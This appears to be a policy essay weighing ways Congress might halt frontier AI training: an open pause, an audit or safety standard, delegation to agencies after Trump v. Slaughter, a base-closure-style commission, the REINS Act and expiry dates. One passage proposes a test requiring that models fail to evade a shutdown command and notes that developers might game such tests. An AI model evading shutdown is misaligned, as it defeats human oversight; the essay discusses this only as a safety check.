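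Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the same provision, which overrides state laws, has made the bill unpopular with certain Democrats and AI safety advocates. These opponents may well want a halt, so a count of the bill's supporters and opponents is a very poor measure of how many members would accept one. A fairer comparison would need an audit bill whose supporters all understood that it would stop training, and no such bill exists.

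A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has the same mixture of aims. Lau and colleagues report that its more than two dozen members, from both parties, want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership in the field. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, goes further and wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Its members can support this authority while hoping the government never uses it.

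Legislators may also avoid a pause because they think it would be a mistake. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China." A member who believes this isn't avoiding blame when she votes for audits, and she may fear that the halt would succeed.

A popular bill still faces several obstacles, whichever form it takes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, an override would need two-thirds of each chamber. That means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, even with every Democrat in favour. Those Republicans' supporters resemble the Trump voters in the last row of the table more than the average adult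 in the first.

The threat of a veto could make an open pause easier to vote for. If members of Congress are sure that Trump will veto it, they can take credit for their vote without facing any losses, because no company will have to stop. Something similar may have happened in New York in 2010, when both chambers passed a pause on fracking that the governor vetoed. A large vote for an AI pause in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that Congress would pass one under a president ready to sign it.

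Milder bills are not easy to pass either. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said in late September that their talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The election may have changed this. Nat Purser told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress, though she has reason to sound hopeful because her research institute supports compulsory audits.

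### Developers can read a standard

A company employs people to work out how a safety test would affect it. If its engineers expect to fail the test, the company has as much reason to fight the test as to fight a pause.

The tests that become law without much opposition from developers will therefore tend to be ones they expect to meet, and these won't halt anything. California's utilities accepted conditions on nuclear waste that did stop new plants, but they did so to avoid something worse. AI companies might make the same choice if a pause looked likely. A strong campaign for an open pause could then help pass a standard that stops training, even if the pause itself never gets a vote. In December, the advocacy group Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. The campaign could have this effect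 even if the group doesn't intend it.

Developers may also disagree with each other. A company that leads in safety research might support a test that it expects only its rivals to fail. If it were right, the test would stop its rivals and give it a commercial advantage, but would not halt AI development as a whole.

The FRONTIER Act shows how support can shrink as a bill gets stricter. Politico reported in November that Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican coauthor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. We don't know which change he objected to, and his objection may have had nothing to do with the risk of stopping development.

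Developers who lose the argument in Congress can also lobby the agency that writes the rules, as bankers planned to do with the Dodd-Frank Act. An open pause leaves officials with fewer decisions to lobby over, though developers could still lobby over definitions, such as which data centres count as working "at scale".

### Passing a bill is only half of it

If Congress enacted a standard in 2027, an agency would have to turn it into a requirement. Under most current proposals, the officials in charge would answer to a president who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. His appointees could write a lenient requirement, write a strict one and rarely enforce it, or take so long that the next president inherits the work.

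They might not always be lenient, as Anthropic found in June. But that episode suggests only that this administration will briefly stop a particular model when it has its own reasons, which is much more limited than a general halt.

It helps to separate two probabilities:

chance of a halt = chance that the bill passes × chance that a halt follows if it does

Suppose, for illustration, that an open pause has a 5 per cent chance of passing and a 90 per cent chance of causing a halt if it passes. Suppose also that a standard has a 40 per cent chance of passing and a 10 per cent chance of causing a halt if it passes. The pause then has a 4.5 per cent chance of causing a halt (0.05 × 0.9), while the standard has a 4 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.1), even though it is eight times as likely to pass.

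The 10 per cent figure is low because several things have to happen in turn. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the agency issues a binding requirement, a 40 per cent chance that developers can't meet it, a 60 per cent chance that officials enforce it against them, and a 70 per cent chance that the order survives in court. The product is about 10 per cent. An open pause avoids most of these steps, though companies could still sue and a later Congress could repeal it.

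Drafters can raise the second probability by changing the default, so that training stays illegal until the agency approves it. But developers would notice this at once, and so would legislators who don't want a halt, so the first probability would fall. The table adds two more invented cases:

| Invented case | Open pause | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The president opposes restraint, and training may continue unless the agency objects | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
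| The same president, but training is illegal until the agency approves it | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.056 |
| The president favours restraint, and training may continue unless the agency objects | 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

Small changes to the guesses reverse the order, so which number is larger means little. Blame avoidance mainly affects the chance that a bill passes. It has much less effect on whether an agency will later refuse a model, which depends on who runs the agency, what the law provides if the agency does nothing, and how good developers are at safety engineering.

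On the evidence to early December 2026, a safety standard of some kind is more likely to become law than an open pause. This seems to be mostly because a standard can attract people who think it won't stop anything. There is less evidence that it would attract people who want a halt but are afraid to vote for one. The most plausible examples are Republicans whose districts favor both Trump and caution about AI.

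An audit law can also change the chances of a later open pause. Once Congress has passed one, members can answer worried voters by pointing to it, which makes it politically easier to refuse to go further. An open pause might then become less likely than if Congress had passed nothing. But it could become more likely if an audit turned up alarming results that became public, because members could cite them when they voted for a pause.

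## What does a halt by standard cost in accountability, and can the law reduce that cost?

Legislators can vote for a safety standard without saying whether they want AI development to stop. That may help the standard pass, but if the standard then halts development, it is harder for voters to hold anyone responsible, including voters who support the halt.

### What voters lose

Suppose an agency rejects every large model in 2029, and a voter looks up what her representative did. Schoenbrod notes that the Constitution requires each chamber to publish how its members voted whenever a fifth of those present ask. But the voter can't tell from a recorded vote for safety tests whether her representative wanted the tests to stop the industry or expected every developer to pass.

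Legislators also never have to debate the stop itself. If they were openly considering a pause, somebody would ask how long it should last, what happens if China carries on, and who helps the workers who lose their jobs. The agency might not consider those questions either, because it may weigh only what its statute allows. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not consider costs when it set national air quality standards. If Congress told an AI agency to judge only whether a model was safe, officials might have to ignore jobs and competition with China, in which case nobody in government would have decided whether the halt did more good than harm.

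The end of the halt could attract even less attention than the beginning. A developer that is refused permission can sue because it can show what it lost. Someone who thinks the agency approved a dangerous model may be unable to sue, because federal courts require a concrete injury and often don't count a risk that everybody shares. Judges would therefore examine the agency's refusals more often than its approvals. In England, ministers lifted the fracking moratorium by announcement in 2022, and members of Parliament voted on fracking only because the opposition forced a vote.

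### A safety law that stops nothing

The halt may also never come. Suppose Congress orders an agency to write safety requirements for large models and lets training continue in the meantime. While the agency spends years on its first proposal, legislators can campaign on the AI safety law they passed and win votes from people who wanted protection and haven't received it.

Schoenbrod, in *Consent of the Governed*, draws on his experience as an environmental advocate to argue that delegation often lets members of Congress avoid blame for failing to deliver protection. He sued the EPA in the 1970s over lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the agency regulate fuel additives but left it to decide what to do about lead. The EPA issued an air quality standard for lead in 1978, after a lawsuit forced it to. Congress did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles by name until 1990, and the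 ban took effect in 1996, when few American filling stations still sold it.

Courts can enforce a deadline that Congress writes into a statute, but Congress can also postpone it, as it did for the EPA in 1977. Judges rarely intervene when an agency has no clear duty to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

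An AI law that stops nothing is probably a bigger danger than a halt nobody voted for, because so many supporters of the current bills don't want to stop anything.

### Schoenbrod's charge

Schoenbrod thinks delegation harms democracy even when legislators have respectable reasons for it, because voters govern only if their representatives take personal responsibility for the important decisions. Under the Constitution, a new law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president, so either chamber can block a bill by doing nothing. Once Congress has delegated, an agency's rule doesn't need their approval, and it stands unless enough of them agree to remove it.

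Schoenbrod (1986), in *Separation of Powers and the Powers That Be*, distinguishes statutes that state a rule from statutes that state only a goal. A ban on emitting more than a set number of pounds of a pollutant is a rule, while a ban on emitting more than the agency finds reasonable states only a goal, even though it looks like a rule. Under the second statute, the agency could let a factory double its emissions or make it cut them to zero, so neither the factory's owner nor its neighbours can tell from the text what Congress has done to them.

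A rule doesn't have to be precise to pass this test. American employment law forbids hiring by sex or religion except where the job truly requires it, and courts have argued over that exception for decades. Schoenbrod still counts the law as a rule because it settles most cases clearly and gives judges the values to apply in the hard ones.

By this test, "no one may train a model above size X" is a rule, and adding "unless the agency finds it safe" turns it into a goal. With that exception, a developer knows what it may not do today but not how safe a model would have to be, because Congress hasn't decided how much danger is acceptable.

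Schoenbrod once argued that Congress could make all the rules itself after a transition period, but in *Consent of the Governed* he accepts that it could hardly do so, given how many rules the government now issues. He now wants the Supreme Court to strike down significant new regulations unless the legislative process has approved them.

He also thinks that delegation has contributed to the loss of trust in the federal government. The share of voters who trusted it to do the right thing most of the time fell from about three-quarters in 1964 to about a sixth in 2019. But the Vietnam War, Watergate and many other events in that period may also have lowered trust. Distrust may also lead to delegation, if Stiglitz is right that voters who distrust Congress prefer it to delegate.

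### Mashaw's defence

Mashaw (1985) argued in *Prodelegation* that administrators should make political decisions. One of his two main arguments is that voters can hold the president responsible for what agencies do. The whole country elects the president, who appoints the agencies' heads. If Congress fixed every detail by statute, a new president could change very little, so presidential elections would matter less.

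The other part of this view is that delegation replaces one kind of accountability with a procedural kind that may be more demanding. An agency making a rule normally has to give notice, answer comments, explain its decision and leave a record for a court to examine. A member of Congress can vote for a bill without explaining the vote to a court or anyone else.

In *Greed, Chaos, and Governance* (1997), which Schoenbrod quotes, Mashaw also doubts that more specific votes would tell voters much. People choose a representative by predicting what she will do about future issues, most of which nobody has thought of yet. Knowing that she is broadly pro-business or pro-labour helps them more than knowing how she voted on wording she didn't control.

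That seems reasonable for a minimum wage bill, where a member's general outlook is a good guide to her vote, but her outlook is a poor guide on AI. Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average scores on AI safety in Newsweek's ratings, so voters can't predict from a member's party alone whether she would support a halt. A vote on a named halt would show them her position, which they couldn't easily learn any other way.

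Voters also have a limited ability to hold the president responsible. A presidential election combines hundreds of issues in one choice, and a president in a second term can't run again. Voters who disliked a halt ordered in 2026 could vote against Donald Trump's party but not against Trump himself.

Legal scholars disagree about how much presidential control can achieve. Kagan (2001), a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, argued that a president who directs agencies makes them more accountable and more effective. Bressman (2003) replied that presidential control cannot make agencies legitimate, because its defenders misunderstand the role of political accountability in the Constitution and treat arbitrary decisions as a separate, routine problem. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests why arbitrariness matters. The administration was clearly responsible,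 but within weeks it changed its condition for lifting the suspension.

### Emergency orders and secret evaluations

Mashaw's procedural argument applies much better to an agency that spends two years writing a rule than to one that suspends a model over a weekend. Voters might not know about an unpublished provisional order under the FRONTIER Act while it was in force, and so could not judge it. The argument applies better to final orders, because they come with published findings that a court can review.

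Secrecy can be justified. If the NSA found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing the full reasons might help that person too. But officials could use the same argument to conceal a weak case, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the secrecy was justified.

A statute could separate the facts that are dangerous to publish from those that are merely embarrassing. It could require the agency to announce immediately that it had stopped a model, which official had signed the order and which section of the law applied. A judge and a few members of Congress could examine the technical evidence in private. This would restore some accountability without publishing instructions for a weapon. Few legislators should oppose it, except those who would prefer not to see the evidence because they couldn't then easily claim that officials had hidden it from them.

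Approvals need the same treatment. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the NSA missed its deadline. That would leave no decision or reasons to examine, even if the agency had delayed deliberately. Drafters could require an official to sign a short statement whenever the agency allowed a release, including by missing the deadline.

### Who controls the agency after *Trump v. Slaughter*?

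The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) makes it much harder to arrange for experts in the United States to decide independently of the president. Supporters of delegation often assume that experts will have this independence.

In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law let him remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but he said that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from being fired without such cause.

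Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. He concluded that officials who exercise this power must be removable at will. He defended this on grounds of accountability, writing that when officials use power badly, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire."

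An AI agency that could refuse permission to train a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions without cause. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but it relied on the bank's distinct historical tradition, and a new AI commission could hardly claim a similar one.

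In practice, a president may not try to control every decision. *Subdelegating Powers* (2017) points out that agency heads pass much of their authority down, so career staff whom the president can't easily fire often make the decision. That protection is weakening too. In his *Slaughter* concurrence, Justice Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that brings tens of thousands more government jobs under an exception to the usual protections against dismissal. He also notes that the White House has extended its review of proposed rules to many agencies that used to be independent.

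The ruling strengthens Mashaw's claim that voters can judge the president for what agencies do, and weakens any claim that an AI agency would be neutral. It may not expose legislators to more blame, because they could blame the president for a halt as easily as they could blame a commission, although this would be awkward for members of the president's own party. The ruling leaves most current AI bills largely unaffected, because they already give the decision to officials whom the president can remove.

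Supporters of a lasting halt lose more, because a future president could replace the commissioners and have the new ones lift the halt. *Administrative States* argues similarly, about presidential control in general, that what one president achieves through the agencies is vulnerable at the next election.

Congress would also find it hard to take the power back. Gorsuch argues that a simple majority can give authority to an agency, but a president who likes having that authority will veto a bill to remove it, so Congress may need two-thirds of each chamber. A Congress that regretted giving the Secretary of Commerce power to halt AI might be unable to repeal it, whether it thought the Secretary was using the power too much or too little.

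The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts, or require more than a simple majority of them to agree. On a commission divided between the parties, a decision would then need support from both.

Suppose training is illegal until four members of a five-seat commission vote to allow it. A president who fired two reluctant members would have only three votes left, and could not end the halt without persuading the Senate to confirm at least one replacement. If training were legal until four members voted to stop it, the same firings would make a halt impossible. A supermajority requirement protects whatever the default is, so AI developers and supporters of a halt would both fight over the default.

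*Slaughter* also leaves room for independent bodies that have no executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions, and he distinguished enforcing the law from investigating and informing. So a commission that tested AI models and reported the results to Congress could probably be independent of the president, as long as somebody else decided whether to halt the models.

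### Closing military bases with one list

Congress has used a commission to impose painful losses. For about a decade before 1988, the Pentagon closed no major military base in the United States. Most members agreed that the country had too many bases, but each fought to save the one in her own district. A 1988 law, and then the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990, gave the choice of which bases to close to a commission.

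Under the 1990 act, a round of closures worked like this:

1. The Pentagon published a plan for the size of the armed forces and the criteria for choosing bases, giving priority to military value. The public could comment on the criteria, and Congress could reject them by statute.
2. The Secretary of Defense applied the criteria and sent a list of proposed closures to the commission, whose members the president had nominated.
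3. The commission held public hearings and could change the list where the Secretary had departed substantially from the plan or the criteria.
4. The president accepted or rejected the whole list, and could send it back to the commission once.
5. If the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a joint resolution rejecting the whole list within 45 days. Nobody could propose an amendment to save a particular base, and the president could veto the resolution.

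The 1988 round differed slightly, because the Secretary of Defense chose the commission and had to accept or reject its whole list. In every round, at least one chamber held a recorded vote on rejecting the list, and the attempt failed easily:

| Round | Major bases closed | Vote on rejecting the list | Share voting to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | House, 43–381 | 10% |
| 1991 | 26 | House, 60–364 | 14% |
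| 1993 | 28 | Senate, 12–83 | 13% |
| 1995 | 27 | House, 75–343 | 18% |
| 2005 | About 24 | House, 85–324 | 21% |

The single list explains much of this success. A member whose base was on it could testify for the base, vote to reject the list and tell voters that she had done everything possible. The bases still closed, because most members had lost little or nothing, and if they killed the list, the next one might include their own bases.

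Under the procedure, Congress openly debated and decided whether bases should close, but this did less to restore members' accountability to voters. A voter in a town that lost its base would find that her own representative had opposed the closure, and that the members who had allowed it represented other places.

The courts added little accountability. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, but in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the president's decision to accept the list under the 1990 act. Mashaw's procedural safeguards therefore covered only the commission's hearings and report.

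Congress could adapt the procedure for AI. A commission might propose a single package of prohibited kinds of training, which would take effect if the president accepted it and Congress didn't reject it. Members would cast a recorded vote on the stop itself, and the package ought to be easier to enact than an open pause because they could let it through by voting against rejecting it. The procedure would also fit *Slaughter* fairly well, because the commission would only recommend and the president would decide.

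But the procedure worked for bases because Congress already agreed on the goal and disagreed mainly about who should suffer. Members don't agree that AI training should stop. A general halt also can't spare most districts, since investors and customers live in all of them. The procedure might work better for a narrower law, such as one where Congress had already decided to prohibit the most dangerous kinds of training and needed somebody to identify them.

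Even for base closures, cooperation didn't last. After the 1995 round, Republicans accused President Clinton of trying to save jobs at two air force bases on the closure list, in California and Texas. Congress didn't authorise another round until 2001, and it rejected repeated requests for another in the 2010s.

### Making Congress vote on the agency's rule

A more direct remedy is to stop an important rule from taking effect until Congress approves it. Under the REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny), both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution approving each major rule, generally one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. If they didn't pass the resolution within 70 working days of Congress, the rule would fail. The president could put a rule into effect for 90 days in an emergency.

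The House passed versions of the bill in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate passed none of them. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, reintroduced it in January 2025 as H.R. 142, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law. Nearly all of its support has come from Republicans, so the new Democratic majorities are unlikely to revive it.

Applied to AI, the REINS Act would restore both the traceable vote and the debate. If an agency wrote a standard that developers could not meet, legislators would have to approve it knowing what it would do. Schoenbrod would welcome this, but legislators would only have postponed the hard vote, and they would lose most of the protection from blame that made the standard attractive.

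Requiring Congress to approve the agency's rule would also make a halt less likely. In the invented case, a standard has a 40 per cent chance of passing and a 10 per cent chance of causing a halt if it does, so the chance of a halt is 4 per cent. If Congress also has to approve the rule, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it will, the chance of a halt falls to 1.2 per cent (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3). The second vote might reassure opponents and make the original bill easier to pass, but even if the bill's chance of passing rose to 60 per cent, the chance of a halt would be only 1.8 per cent.

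The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already lets Congress vote to *disapprove* a rule through a fast-track procedure. The agency then cannot reissue the rule in substantially the same form without new legislation.

A vote on the resolution can inform voters even when the president would veto it. Thirty senators can force a resolution out of committee and towards a vote, so a minority could put the whole Senate on record about a rule that halted AI or ended a halt.

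Since this procedure already exists, Congress could pass an AI standard without adding anything that might lose it votes. But if nobody forces a vote on the agency's rule, members can stay silent and the rule stands.

Neither procedure would cover an order aimed at a particular company, because both apply only to general rules. A Secretary of Commerce could therefore suspend one developer's model under the FRONTIER Act without either kind of vote. To make Congress accountable for such orders, drafters would need to add a separate requirement, perhaps a vote before the Secretary could renew an order a second time.

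### Setting an expiry date

Congress could put an expiry date on an open pause or on an agency's power to impose a halt. Members would then have to vote again to keep either one in force, and by that time they would know much more about what the law had done.

The federal ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" shows both the attraction and the weakness of a time limit. The House passed the ban by 216 votes to 214 in May 1994, and it became law that September with a ten-year limit. With a margin that small, any concession that reassured a few members could matter. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, as an amendment to another bill, but then rejected that bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired that September.

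An expiry date favors opponents of the law, who can end it without a debate just by preventing a vote on an extension. A two-year AI pause could lapse because House leaders kept a popular extension off the agenda, and most members would never have to say which side they were on.

Drafters could guarantee a vote on renewal shortly before the expiry date, using a fast-track procedure like the one for disapproving rules. This would make it harder for the halt to end quietly, although either chamber can change its own procedures if a majority wants to avoid the vote. An expiry date should make an open pause easier to pass, since it limits how much developers could lose. Its effect on a halt by standard is less certain, because developers who expect an agency's power to lapse in three years may tolerate the bill and then spend those years delaying the rules.

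### Naming the halt and delegating the test for lifting it

Congress could also order the halt itself and delegate only the decision about when training can resume. The statute would bar anyone from training a model above a given size until an agency finds that developers have met certain conditions. California's 1976 law on nuclear waste worked much like this. A legislator who voted for such a statute could hardly deny having voted for a halt.

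The idea is much older than California's law. An early Congress passed a trade embargo that would come back into force if the president found that other nations were not respecting American neutrality. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813). Schoenbrod recounts in *Consent of the Governed* that the justices thought Congress had made the rule and the president had only determined whether the events it named had occurred.

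The wording of the condition determines how much accountability this restores. If training may resume when "the agency finds it safe", Congress has ordered the halt but left officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. A condition that outsiders can check would be better, such as a requirement that independent testers fail to make a model evade a shutdown command in a specified series of trials. Legislators may choose a bad test, and developers may learn to pass it without making their models safe, but the public could see if officials lifted the halt without the required evidence.

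The statute also has to say what happens after the agency makes its finding. There are at least three possibilities:

- The finding ends the halt immediately.
- The finding ends the halt after a waiting period, unless Congress rejects it.
- The halt continues until Congress votes to end it.

The first version lets officials whom the president can fire decide when the halt ends. The second gives Congress less of a chance to object than it appears to. Over about 50 years, Congress had written nearly 300 "legislative vetoes" into statutes, by the Supreme Court's count, which let it overturn executive decisions without the president's approval. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court ruled that Congress must present such votes to the president, who can veto them. So a president who wanted the halt to end could protect the agency's finding with the support of just over a third of either chamber.

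The third version restores the most accountability, because legislators would vote by name both to start the halt and to end it. An independent commission could still test the models and publish its findings, but it would only advise Congress. Supporters of AI development would object that a minority in the Senate could block the vote to end the halt long after the commission had declared the technology safe. Guaranteeing a simple-majority vote within, say, 60 days of the commission's report would partly answer that objection.

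All three versions require an open vote at the start, so none gives legislators the protection that a halt by standard would. They should still be somewhat easier to enact than a pause with no condition for ending it. A legislator can tell a worried company that the halt will end when the evidence is good enough, which should reduce the blame for an open vote without necessarily reducing the credit. The pause that most adults supported in the Verasight poll also had such a condition.

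The first version should be the easiest of the three to pass, because cautious members would have to vote only once. Requiring a second vote to end the halt would please supporters who distrust the president's appointees, but it would frighten developers. It would also worry legislators, who might have to explain after an accident why they had voted to let training resume.
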